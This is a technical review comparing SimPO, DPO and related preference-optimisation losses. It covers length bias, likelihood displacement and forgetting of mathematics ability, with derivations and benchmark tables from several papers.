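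| Model | Test | SFT | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | MT-Bench | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 |
| | Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | MT-Bench | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 |
| | Arena-Hard | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | MT-Bench | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 |
| | Arena-Hard | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 |

DPO beat SimPO on Arena-Hard with all three models. With Gemma 3, the SimPO model lost almost every comparison, although it still did better than the SFT model on MT-Bench. With Qwen3, SimPO beat DPO on MT-Bench.

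The apparent loss of SimPO's advantage on newer models may reflect how Afanasyev and Iov ran their comparison. They were proposing their own loss and didn't tune the baselines. They used the same learning rate for every method, although Meng and colleagues had found that the learning rate has a large effect on the results and that the best one differs between methods. They ran DPO at its customary β of 0.1 and SimPO with γ = 0.2, below the recommended range of 0.5 to 1.5. They don't report the β they used for SimPO.

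That omission makes the SimPO results hard to interpret, because the required gap per token is γ/β. With β = 2, a margin of 0.2 requires chosen tokens to be about 1.1 times as probable as rejected ones, which is almost no margin. With β = 0.1, the value they gave DPO, the same margin requires chosen tokens to be seven times as probable, more than three times the ratio in any of Meng and colleagues' published settings. Either choice could have hurt SimPO. The experiment shows that SimPO can fail badly without tuning for the model, which is a real drawback. But a fair test of SimPO against DPO on Qwen3 or Gemma 3 would first have to search over β, γ and the learning rate.

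## What can go wrong when no reference model holds the policy in place?

SimPO uses the SFT model only as the starting point for training. The loss does not depend on how far the policy has moved from that model, so a change that widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses lowers the loss even if it makes the model's other outputs much worse. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse in properly tuned runs, but they warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model's answers degenerate.

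### What keeps the policy near its starting point

Without the KL penalty in RLHF, the best policy puts all its probability on the single response with the highest reward. In the earlier toy case, it would always answer "blue". Raheja and Pochhi call this preference collapse and warn that it erases minority tastes.

That result doesn't apply directly to SimPO, which doesn't maximise an expected reward. SimPO's loss has no finite optimum, because each pair's loss keeps falling as its gap grows. DPO has the same problem, more than its derivation suggests. As Afanasyev and Iov recount, Azar and colleagues showed that when one response always wins, DPO's implicit reward tends to infinity and the KL constraint becomes ineffective. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so the loss treats the preferred response as one that always wins.

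Raheja and Pochhi list the target margin as SimPO's form of regularisation. This is misleading, because the margin keeps changing the policy even after the policy has ranked a pair correctly.

Instead of a reference model, Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate, preference data that cover many kinds of task, and the general tendency of large language models to learn new things without forgetting old ones. Their highest learning rate for SimPO was a twentieth of the one they used for supervised fine-tuning. They also passed through the data only once, in batches of 128 pairs, which for UltraFeedback means fewer than 500 updates. The policy stays close to its starting point largely because the updates are few and small.

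Meng and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the starting model while training Mistral Base, and they describe SimPO's as "reasonably small". Raising β reduced the divergence for both SimPO and DPO, more sharply for DPO. Although SimPO's β isn't a KL coefficient, a larger β with γ fixed lowers the required per-token gap in log-probability between the two responses, so the pair's weight in the gradient fades sooner. Lower values of β allowed more drift but gave better AlpacaEval scores. They suggest that staying close to a weak reference model may have little benefit.

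The SimPO paper measured the policy's divergence from the reference model on chosen responses from held-out data. The KL term in RLHF is instead averaged over text the policy writes itself, where degenerate answers would appear. A small divergence on good text written by other models suggests that the policy has not forgotten much, but it is weaker evidence that the policy's own answers have not degenerated.

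### Forgetting school mathematics

The clearest damage in Meng and colleagues' experiments is to scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Their results table includes CPO and ORPO, which also have no reference model but do have a supervised term in their loss.

| Setting | SFT | DPO | SimPO | CPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 33.1 | 42.2 |
| Mistral Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 38.7 | 36.9 |
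| Llama 3 Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 67.4 | 64.6 |

Llama 3 Instruct lost 18 points after SimPO training and 19 after DPO, so the missing reference model can't be the whole cause. The drop was larger with SimPO than with DPO in two settings, by 5 points on Mistral Instruct and 7 on Llama 3 Base. DPO's smaller drop there may be due to the reference model, or its best learning rate may have been lower.

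Models trained with CPO and ORPO, which use no reference model, kept most of their mathematical ability and sometimes improved. The supervised part of the two methods may not be the reason, although Meng and colleagues credit it in ORPO's case. CPO's length-controlled (LC) win rate on Llama 3 Instruct was only 3 points above the SFT model's, so CPO may have preserved mathematical ability because it changed the model little. RRHF also has a supervised part, and its mathematics score on Mistral Base fell to 4.8, the worst of any method.

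The losses were mostly in mathematics. SimPO stayed within 1.5 points of the SFT model in every setting on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It gained between 2 and 14 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The average scores of SimPO and DPO over the six tests Meng and colleagues ran never differed by more than 0.7 points.

Meng and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including the choice of training data and a mismatch between the chat formats used in training and in the test. They also mention work by Pal and colleagues on pairs in which a single token decides the label, such as "2 + 2 = 4" against "2 + 2 = 5". Preference training can widen the gap between the two answers without making the correct one more likely.

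### The learning-rate trade-off

After others reported that the released Llama 3 models had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge, Meng and colleagues repeated the run with the stronger reward model at lower learning rates. They used a version of the tests without worked examples in the prompt, so the scores aren't comparable with those above.

| Learning rate | LC win rate | GSM8K | MMLU |
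|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 26.0% | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ (released model) | 53.7% | 57.4 | 54.9 |

The tradeoff between chat and mathematics gets much worse at the highest learning rate. Training at 5 × 10⁻⁷ raised the LC win rate by 18.6 points and lowered the mathematics score by 1.5. Doubling the learning rate raised the win rate by another 9.1 points but lowered the mathematics score by another 19.6. A developer who looked only at chat benchmarks would have chosen the highest learning rate and missed the loss in mathematics.

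Gemma 2 9B didn't behave this way. Its GSM8K score was 87.4 before training, between 87.4 and 88.3 after SimPO at three learning rates up to 10⁻⁶, and 88.5 after DPO. Meng and colleagues suspect some underlying difference between the two models but don't identify it. They also didn't repeat the sweep with DPO on Llama 3, so it's unclear from these runs whether a reference model would have made the highest learning rate safer.

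Another option is to add a supervised term to SimPO's loss:

$$\ell_{\text{SimPO+SFT}} = \ell_{\text{SimPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

With ArmoRM labels, adding the supervised term raised Llama 3's GSM8K score from 55.7 to 64.1, recovering about two thirds of what SimPO had lost, but the LC win rate fell to 41.4%. Halving the learning rate seems to be the better tradeoff on this model, since it left the LC win rate at 44.6% and preserved nearly all of the mathematics performance. But Meng and colleagues report only one result for the supervised term, and a smaller λ might have done better.

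### How the gap can widen while the chosen response becomes less likely

The pair used earlier had average log-likelihoods of −1.00 for the chosen response and −1.10 for the rejected one. If training moves them to −1.50 and −2.00, the loss with β = 2 and no margin drops from 0.598 to 0.313, even though the probability of a typical token in the chosen response has fallen from 0.37 to 0.22. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and it happens with DPO too.

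*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible responses, A, B and C, which start with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The training data contain only one preference, for B over A. If training lowers A to 0.1 and B to 0.2, the policy prefers B to A by two to one, matching the label, but it also answers C 70% of the time. No annotator looked at C. If C is harmful, training has made the model worse even though the preference it learned was correct.

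The chosen response can become less likely even though the gradient pushes its probability up. Razin and colleagues, whose 2024 paper Im and colleagues summarise, studied a simplified model and traced this effect to the geometry of the model's internal representations. The same parameters produce both responses, so if the network represents the two in nearly the same way, an update that makes the rejected one less likely also makes the chosen one less likely. Pal and colleagues' arithmetic pairs are an extreme case, since the two responses in each pair differ by one token.

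Length normalisation can also change the probability of an opening that two responses share. In DPO, the opening's log-probability cancels because it has the same coefficient in both rewards. In SimPO, it has a larger coefficient in the shorter response, so the loss pushes the opening's probability down if that response is the rejected one and up if it is the chosen one. This follows from the formula, but how much it matters depends on how often responses share their first words, and none of the experiments here measures the effect.

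### Do length-normalised losses suffer more?

Im and colleagues compared DPO and SimPO by training several models on UltraFeedback and calculating how much the log-probability of each response token had changed from the starting model. In their version of SimPO's loss, β multiplies γ, so their γ is already the required gap per token.

| Model | Loss | Learning rate | Required gap | Mean change per token |
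|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | DPO | 10⁻⁷ | none | −0.30 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | SimPO | 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 | −0.93 |
| OLMo 7B SFT | DPO | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | none | −0.16 |
| OLMo 7B SFT | SimPO | 10⁻⁷ | 0.4 | −0.06 |

SimPO lowered the probabilities three times as much as DPO did on Mistral, but less than half as much on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The settings probably explain most of the reversal. The Mistral run used a gap of 1.6, which requires chosen tokens to be five times as probable as rejected ones and is twice the largest gap in Meng and colleagues' published settings. The OLMo run used a small gap and a lower learning rate than DPO's. On this evidence, the gap and learning rate matter more than whether the loss averages over tokens.

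The drop in likelihood is also very uneven across tokens. On Mistral, the 5% of tokens with the largest falls account for about two thirds of DPO's total drop and half of SimPO's. Many of these are ordinary tokens such as full stops, line breaks, "the", and fragments of longer words. Im and colleagues think answers get better even as likelihoods fall because most tokens barely change. They also point out that tokens that start with a low probability have the largest gradients, which may be why a few of them change so much.

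### Exploiting an average

Averaging keeps length from directly affecting the score, but predictable text can easily raise it. Suppose a 100-token answer has an average log-likelihood of −1.00, and the model then repeats itself for another 100 tokens. Repetition is very easy to predict. If each repeated token has a log-likelihood of −0.05, the average rises to −0.53, and with β = 2 the reward rises from −2.00 to −1.05. The summed log-probability falls slightly, from −100 to −105.

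In ordinary training the policy can't do this, because the responses are fixed. The problem would arise if a developer used SimPO's reward to choose among new answers, as Chen and colleagues did with DPO's reward. The repetitive text that Meng and colleagues reported came from the version without length normalisation. But averaging doesn't always prevent repetition. Fan and colleagues got repetitive text from ξ-DPO, which also compares averages, when they set its target too high.

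A more immediate weakness is that a very small part of a response can shift its average log-probability. In Im and colleagues' Mistral run with SimPO, the largest fall in any single token's log-probability was 31.5. In a rejected response of 200 tokens, that fall would lower the average by 0.16, which is more than the target gap of 0.12 in Meng and colleagues' Mistral Instruct setting. A policy could therefore meet the target by making one token extremely unlikely, without learning anything about the rest of the response.

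### Does averaging teach the model to stop early?

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *REFA*, argue that length normalisation encourages truncation. They reason that longer coherent responses tend to have a higher average log-likelihood, so shortening a rejected response would lower its average and reduce the loss. They conclude that the policy can satisfy the loss by ending bad answers early, without learning what makes them bad.

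Training can't shorten the rejected response, whose length is fixed in the data, but the policy can lower that response's probability by making the end-of-text token more likely at every position before the response ends. Training on the chosen response has the opposite effect at each of its own positions. In DPO, a long chosen response has the stronger effect because it has more tokens. SimPO removes that advantage by averaging over tokens, and how far the result favours stopping depends on the data.

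SimPO gives the final token more weight in a short response than in a long one. A short chosen response therefore pushes the policy toward stopping far more strongly than a long one does, and a short rejected response pushes it away from stopping there just as strongly. If annotators often prefer short answers, SimPO will probably shorten the policy's responses faster than DPO.

The support for the starting point is a plot of average log-likelihood against length on UltraFeedback, for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. It shows the expected trend, and the correlation of 0.34 that Meng and colleagues found for SimPO agrees with it. But the plot compares different responses rather than shortened versions of the same response, and it doesn't show what a policy does after training. The formal conjecture is only that *some* coherent responses become more predictable per token as they get longer, which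 is an even weaker claim.

SimPO lengthened answers in three of Meng and colleagues' four main settings, which suggests that truncation isn't a general problem. SimPO may still truncate particular kinds of answer, since an average length wouldn't show this.

The remedy in *REFA* is a penalty on ending early. For each response $y$ to a prompt, it adds

$$\lambda\, P_\theta(\text{end of text at } |y|)\,\max(0,\, L - |y|),$$

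where $L$ is the length of the longest response to that prompt. If the responses have 200 and 400 tokens, the penalty discourages the policy from stopping after the shorter one and leaves the longer one alone. It applies to chosen and rejected responses alike, so a concise answer that annotators preferred is penalised for being concise. As a cure for truncation this is reasonable, but as a treatment for length bias it points in the wrong direction.

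The main scores fit that reading. In *REFA*, Gupta and colleagues report a raw win rate of 60.3% and an LC win rate of 52.2% for Llama 3 8B Instruct trained over several rounds on its own answers. A raw win rate 8 points above the LC win rate usually means that the answers are longer than the baseline's. SimPO with ArmoRM labels had a higher LC win rate than raw win rate. *REFA* also compares whole sets of responses instead of pairs, so its scores don't isolate the effect of the penalty.

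### Holding up the chosen response and the rejected tokens

SLIME, the loss that Afanasyev and Iov proposed in 2026, needs no reference model and tries to prevent displacement directly. Writing $\Delta$ for the gap $a_w - a_l$, the loss for one pair is

$$\ell_{\text{SLIME}} = -\lambda_w a_w + \lambda_l\, \mathbb{E}_{t \in y_l}\Big[\mathrm{softplus}\big(-\log \pi_\theta(t) - \delta\big)^p\Big] + \lambda_d \max(0,\, m_h - \Delta)\;\sigma\big(-\kappa(\Delta - m_s)\big).$$

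The term with $\lambda_w$ is a supervised term on the chosen response. The term with $\lambda_l$ stops tokens in the rejected response from becoming extremely unlikely, on the grounds that a bad answer still contains good grammar and often some sound reasoning. Softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$, is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to $z$ for large positive ones. With the published settings of δ = 1.25 and $p$ = 2.5, a token with a probability of 0.5 contributes about 0.14 to the $\lambda_l$ term before weighting, a token at 0.01 contributes 21, and a token at one in a million contributes 560. The term targets the kind of outlier that Im and colleagues found.

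The last term widens the gap, but it drops to exactly zero once the gap reaches $m_h$, which Afanasyev and Iov set to 1.5. SimPO's loss has no such cutoff, so it keeps pushing the gap wider.

| Model | MT-Bench: DPO / SLIME | Arena-Hard: DPO / SLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.92 / 5.49 | 11.1 / 9.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.30 / 5.93 | 39.0 / 39.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.15 / 6.15 | 11.8 / 13.1 |

SLIME beat DPO on MT-Bench with all three models, but the differences on Arena-Hard were within the margin of error. Removing the supervised term on Gemma 3 cut the MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, the largest loss from removing any one part. Removing the protection for rejected tokens cut the score to 5.74. That smaller drop could be chance, because changing the exponent $p$ moved the score by up to half a point with no clear trend.

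Afanasyev and Iov treat SimPO's near-total failure on Gemma 3, where it scored 0.7 on Arena-Hard, as evidence that losses based only on a margin make models "unlearn" good answers. They infer this from benchmark scores and do not report the likelihood of the chosen responses. Their ablation complicates this explanation, because SLIME without its supervised term still scored 11.1. Either the protection for rejected tokens is enough to prevent the collapse by itself, or SimPO's untuned settings caused it. A run with neither protection would help distinguish these explanations.

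### Conserving the probability of the pair

The remedy that Im and colleagues propose leaves the original loss in place and adds a penalty when the pair as a whole gains or loses probability:

$$R = \lambda\left(\log \frac{e^{a_w} + e^{a_l}}{e^{b_w} + e^{b_l}}\right)^2.$$

Here $b_w$ and $b_l$ are the average log-likelihoods of the two responses under the reference model, so each exponential is a typical token probability. For the example pair, these probabilities start at 0.37 and 0.33, which sum to 0.70. If training moves them to 0.45 and 0.25, the gap widens but the sum stays at 0.70, so the penalty is zero. If both fall, as in the earlier example with averages of −1.50 and −2.00, the sum drops to 0.36 and the penalty is 0.45λ.

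With λ = 0.1, the largest value they tried, the penalty rises by 0.045, while the same move lowers the SimPO loss by 0.285. The penalty therefore discourages displacement slightly relative to the alternatives but does not prevent it.

Im and colleagues call the modified losses N-DPO and N-SimPO. N-DPO also divides DPO's log-ratios by response length. The table gives the LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the change in average score on seven tests of knowledge and common sense.

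| Loss | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | OLMo 7B SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.7% / −2.8 | 21.7% / −3.3 | 9.0% / −1.6 |
| N-DPO | 25.5% / −1.0 | 25.0% / +3.0 | 9.9% / +0.7 |
| SimPO | 26.3% / −3.3 | 26.7% / +1.1 | 5.2% / −0.7 |
| N-SimPO | 26.1% / −3.4 | 25.5% / +3.7 | 8.7% / −4.8 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 20.1% / +3.9 | 4.1% / +0.5 | 2.7% / −4.9 |

N-DPO beat DPO on both measures with every model. For SimPO, the penalty did not help on Mistral, and on the other two models it improved one measure at the expense of the other. The supervised term lowered DPO's win rate every time, much as it had lowered SimPO's in Meng and colleagues' run. On OLMo it also lowered scores on the other tests.

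Some of these gains may have little to do with displacement. N-DPO used three times DPO's learning rate on all three models, and it lowered token probabilities more than DPO did on Mistral (0.48 against 0.30) and OLMo (0.38 against 0.16). When Im and colleagues removed only the penalty from N-DPO, its LC win rate fell by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Llama 3.1's improvement on the other tests is also suspect. Its MMLU score started at 43, far below the 62 that Meng and colleagues measured for the older Llama 3, so training may have taught the model to answer in the expected format instead of restoring any knowledge. The seven tests don't include GSM8K, where preference training had done the most harm.

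N-SimPO also gives up SimPO's main practical advantage, because the penalty needs the reference model's probabilities for both responses in every pair.

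## Can length bias be reduced while keeping the reference model?

Developers can correct DPO's length bias without removing the reference model. They can add a length penalty to the loss, count the same number of tokens in both responses, average the log-ratios instead of summing them, or change the preference data. These methods still need the reference model's probabilities, so they don't offer SimPO's savings in time and memory.

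### A length penalty: R-DPO

Park and colleagues start from the RLHF objective and charge the policy a constant α for every token it writes:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $r$ is still the reward behind the annotators' choices, including any liking they have for long answers. The rest of the derivation follows DPO's, with $r - \alpha|y|$ in place of $r$. The optimal policy is

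$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x) + \alpha|y|.$$

As before, the term with $Z$ cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses. The loss for one pair, with $\hat r_\theta$ as DPO's implicit reward, is

$$\ell_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\Big).$$

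The plus sign accounts for annotators' preference for length rather than rewarding the policy for it. The sigmoid predicts which response annotators chose, and R-DPO assumes that length is part of the reason for their choice. The policy therefore learns less when the chosen response is longer, because length already explains some of the preference, and more when it is shorter, because annotators chose it despite its length.

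For the pair with a 400-token chosen response and a 200-token rejected one, the extra term is +2 when α = 0.01. At the start of training, when both implicit rewards are zero, the pair's loss is 0.13 and its weight in the gradient is 0.12, compared with 0.69 and 0.50 in DPO. With the labels swapped, the term is −2, the loss is 2.13 and the weight is 0.88. The pair with the shorter chosen response therefore has over seven times the weight of the other. Park and colleagues describe this as a separate learning rate for each example.

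The optimal policy divides the length penalty by β, so even α = 0.01 can have a large effect. With β = 0.1, 200 extra tokens lower a response's log-probability by 20 compared with the unpenalised optimum, which multiplies its probability by about two billionths. Halving β doubles the effect on the log-probability, so α and β need tuning together.

R-DPO keeps DPO's sums over tokens but adds a term that can offset the length term in the reward gap. The two cancel exactly when α equals −β times the average of the two responses' mean log-ratios. For example, if both mean log-ratios are −0.05 and β is 0.1, α must be 0.005. However, α stays fixed while the log-ratios change during training. If training makes them positive, the extra term adds to the length term.

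### What R-DPO does to length and quality

Park and colleagues tested R-DPO with Pythia 2.8B on HH and TL;DR, using GPT-4 to compare its answers with the chosen responses in each dataset. At the same β, R-DPO's length penalty made answers much shorter. It slightly raised the win rate on HH and slightly lowered it on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant.

The gains are larger when the runs compared have answers of the same length. Length-penalised runs with a small β produced answers about as long as those from runs with β = 0.5, but their win rates were nearly 20% higher on HH and nearly 15% higher on TL;DR. Their policies had also moved further from the reference model. A large β keeps answers short by preventing the policy from changing much, while a length penalty lets it change in other ways.

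The penalty removed the early peak seen with ordinary DPO on HH. The penalised run improved steadily over two epochs, and its answers hardly got longer. It finished with a higher win rate than DPO, answers about half as long, and less than 40% of DPO's KL divergence from the reference model. The model could therefore keep learning from the data after the point where ordinary DPO peaked.

Even when a strong penalty made the implicit reward correlate negatively with length on responses from the dataset, the reward still favoured longer answers among those the policy generated. Anyone using an R-DPO model's implicit reward to rank new answers would therefore have to correct for length.

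Park and colleagues give inconsistent values for α. For TL;DR they report 0.05 in one experiment and 0.2 and 0.5 in another, and for HH the values range from 0.005 to 0.1. A developer using R-DPO should treat these as starting points for a search.

The effect was much smaller when Meng and colleagues tested R-DPO as a baseline. The table gives the length-controlled (LC) win rate and the average length of AlpacaEval 2 answers in characters.

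| Setting | DPO | R-DPO | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 15.1%, 1,477 | 17.4%, 1,335 | −10% |
| Mistral Instruct | 26.8%, 1,808 | 27.3%, 1,784 | −1% |
| Llama 3 Base | 18.2%, 1,585 | 17.6%, 1,529 | −4% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 40.3%, 1,883 | 41.1%, 1,854 | −2% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, stronger labels | 48.2%, 2,000 | 48.0%, 1,933 | −3% |

R-DPO shortened answers in every setting, but the change was clear only on Mistral Base, where its answers were still 46% longer than the SFT model's. Meng and colleagues tuned each method for performance, so a stronger penalty might have shortened the answers further but lowered the win rate. R-DPO also did not improve school mathematics. On Llama 3 Instruct, it scored 43.9 on GSM8K, below DPO's 49.8.

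### Counting the same number of tokens: SamPO and LD-DPO

R-DPO corrects the reward gap after DPO has added up the log-ratios. SamPO, from Lu and colleagues, changes which ones it adds up. Write $\rho_t(y)$ for the log-ratio of the $t$-th token in response $y$, and $m$ for the length of the shorter response. SamPO draws $m$ token positions at random from each response, which gives the sets $S_w$ and $S_l$, and ignores the rest:

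$$\ell_{\text{SamPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t\in S_w}\rho_t(y_w) - \beta\sum_{t\in S_l}\rho_t(y_l)\Big), \qquad |S_w| = |S_l| = m = \min(|y_w|,|y_l|).$$

For the 400/200 pair, SamPO uses 200 random tokens from the chosen response and all 200 from the rejected one. In the earlier example with mean log-ratios of 0.01 and −0.03, DPO's reward gap depended on which response was longer. With β = 0.1, SamPO's gap averages 0.8 either way. The two responses also contribute equal numbers of token gradients, so the longer one doesn't dominate the update. A pair of long responses still has more influence than a pair of short ones.

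Randomly sampling tokens adds noise to the reward. If the log-ratios within the long response have a standard deviation of 0.3, its reward varies by about 0.3 between draws. This noise seems to average out over a training run. When Lu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with three random seeds, updating the reference model between epochs, the length-controlled win rates ranged only from 34.0% to 35.1%.

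LD-DPO, from Liu and colleagues, keeps every token but gives less weight to those beyond the length of the shorter response. Its implicit reward is

$$r_{\text{LD}}(x,y) = \beta\Big[\sum_{t\le m}\rho_t(y) + \alpha_{\text{LD}}\sum_{t>m}\rho_t(y)\Big], \qquad 0 \le \alpha_{\text{LD}} \le 1.$$

With $\alpha_{\text{LD}}$ = 0.5, the 400-token response counts as if it had 300 tokens. This removes half of the difference in length.

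SamPO discards tokens from anywhere in the longer response, whereas LD-DPO discounts only the end, which may affect how the policy learns to stop. At $\alpha_{\text{LD}}$ = 0, the policy would learn nothing from the longer response's end-of-text token, or from a conclusion that made the answer better. An intermediate value keeps some of that signal, and in the earlier experiment with Llama 3 it made answers shorter than DPO's and raised the LC win rate.

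Lu and colleagues compared SamPO with DPO and R-DPO on UltraFeedback. (They call R-DPO "length-normed DPO", but it is Park and colleagues' penalised loss and doesn't divide by length.) They also tested a version that averages the log-ratios and multiplies the result by the mean length of the two responses:

$$\beta\,\frac{|y_w|+|y_l|}{2}\,(\delta_w-\delta_l).$$

The averaged version of DPO keeps the per-token term from the earlier decomposition of the reward gap and drops the length term.

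| Method | Tulu 2 13B: LC / raw win rate | Tulu 2 13B: tokens | Llama 3 8B Instruct: LC / raw win rate | Llama 3 8B Instruct: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 10.0 / 5.1 | 262 | 22.9 / 22.6 | 421 |
| DPO | 15.0 / 10.7 | 372 | 23.2 / 23.3 | 422 |
| R-DPO | 13.4 / 7.5 | 250 | 27.4 / 24.0 | 377 |
| SamPO | 17.6 / 11.8 | 339 | 32.0 / 29.0 | 375 |
| Averaged and rescaled | 14.5 / 9.2 | 283 | not tested | not tested |

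On Tulu 2, R-DPO removed all of DPO's extra length but lost some of its gain in quality. The averaged version kept almost all of DPO's LC win rate while shortening answers by 24%. SamPO had the best win rates but still wrote much longer answers than the SFT model. Lu and colleagues prefer SamPO's sampling to averaging because averaging hides the variation among tokens. That reason is weak, since a sum over randomly sampled tokens is a noisier measure of the same average, but SamPO did score higher.

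SamPO doesn't always produce shorter answers than DPO. With Pythia 2.8B on HH, its answers averaged 113 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO, but on TL;DR its summaries averaged 70 tokens, 29% more than DPO's 54. SamPO beat the SFT model more often than DPO did on both datasets (83% against 74% on HH and 66% against 61% on TL;DR). R-DPO's reported average of 246.28 tokens on HH is hard to believe. It is almost as high as DPO's, although Park and colleagues found a large reduction with the same model and data. Another method in the same table has exactly the same average, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

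SimPO shortened answers much more in these experiments. Its HH answers averaged only 15 tokens, and it would reply "Sure!" where a preferred response offered to send some links. On TL;DR it won just 33% of comparisons, and some of its summaries were ungrammatical. Lu and colleagues used the same γ = 0.3 for both datasets, so tuning γ might have prevented this. Still, the methods with a reference model shortened answers without such extreme results.

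A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model, which can make answers longer or shorter depending on the loss and the data. Lu and colleagues trained Llama 3 with SamPO for one epoch at five values of β. Answers averaged 424 tokens at β = 0.5, about the same as before training, and 317 at β = 0.01. With ordinary DPO, however, Park and colleagues had found that a smaller β led to longer answers.

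Lu and colleagues also had 30 annotators judge answers from a much larger model, based on Qwen1.5-72B, as acceptable or incorrect. The SFT model's answers were acceptable 70% of the time, DPO's 72% and SamPO's 78%. Logical reasoning improved most, from 73% with DPO to 84% with SamPO. Human evaluations of large models are rare in this area, but this one measured quality, not length.

### Length-normalised DPO

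The most direct combination of DPO and SimPO keeps DPO's log-ratio and divides it by the response's length. With $\delta_w$ and $\delta_l$ again as the mean log-ratios per token of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss for one pair is

$$\ell_{\text{LN-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\delta_w-\delta_l)\big).$$

The lengths affect the reward gap only through these averages.

The next table shows how each loss weights the 400/200 pair after training has lowered every token's log-probability by 0.05. This uniform drop doesn't make the policy better at distinguishing the two responses, so an unbiased loss would give the pair a weight of 0.50 whichever response is chosen.

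| Loss | Weight if the longer response is chosen | Weight if the longer response is rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| LD-DPO, β = 0.1, $\alpha_{\text{LD}}$ = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| R-DPO, β = 0.1, α = 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| R-DPO, β = 0.1, α = 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| SamPO, any β | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Length-normalised DPO, any β | 0.50 | 0.50 |

R-DPO treats short and long chosen responses equally only when α matches the state of training. A larger α favours short chosen responses. SamPO and length-normalised DPO don't depend on this match.

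Dividing by length also changes the scale of β. With β = 5, each token's coefficient before weighting is 0.0125 in a 400-token response and 0.025 in a 200-token response. In DPO with β = 0.1, it is 0.1 for every token. For responses of about 300 tokens, β would have to be 30 to match DPO's scale, so β = 5 allows considerably more drift from the reference model.

After other researchers asked whether SimPO's components would improve DPO, Meng and colleagues added length normalisation to it in July 2024. They separately tried subtracting a constant margin, γ, inside the sigmoid of the ordinary DPO loss.

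| Loss | Mistral Base: LC / raw / Arena-Hard | Mistral Instruct: LC / raw / Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 / 12.5 / 10.4 | 26.8 / 24.9 / 16.3 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 21.0 / 17.7 / 15.2 | 21.7 / 20.9 / 15.6 |
| DPO with a constant margin | 15.2 / 12.1 / 10.3 | 23.0 / 24.6 / 14.7 |
| SimPO | 21.5 / 20.8 / 16.6 | 32.1 / 34.8 / 21.0 |

SimPO had its largest lead over DPO on Mistral Base. Length normalisation, which averages over tokens, raised DPO's LC win rate there by 5.9 points, to within half a point of SimPO's, so dropping the reference model seems to have contributed little to that lead. On Mistral Instruct, normalisation lowered DPO's LC win rate by 5.1 points and left it far behind SimPO.

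Adding a constant margin to DPO made no difference on Mistral Base and lowered the length-controlled win rate by 3.8 points on Mistral Instruct. Meng and colleagues suggest that DPO doesn't benefit from a constant margin because the reference model already gives each pair its own margin. With γ = 1, every pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.73 instead of 0.50, so the initial effect is similar to raising the learning rate.

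Meng and colleagues attribute the mixed results for normalisation to the data. They say that UltraFeedback's own pairs, which they used for Mistral Base, have a strong length bias, whereas chosen and rejected responses in the Mistral Instruct data have similar lengths. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that UltraFeedback's chosen responses averaged 269 tokens and its rejected ones 235, a gap of 14%. That is enough to make length a useful shortcut, though "strong" may overstate the bias.

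Balanced data could explain why normalisation didn't help on Mistral Instruct, but not why the score fell by five points. An unsuitable β may be one reason. Results from Im and colleagues also suggest that the drop may not be general. Their N-DPO without its extra penalty is length-normalised DPO, and removing that penalty lowered the LC win rate by at most 1.9 points. The normalised loss must therefore have scored at least 23.6% on Mistral Instruct, where ordinary DPO scored 23.7%, and at least 23.1% on Llama 3.1, where DPO scored 21.7%. However, they trained on different data and used a higher learning rate for the normalised loss.

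### Use in open training recipes

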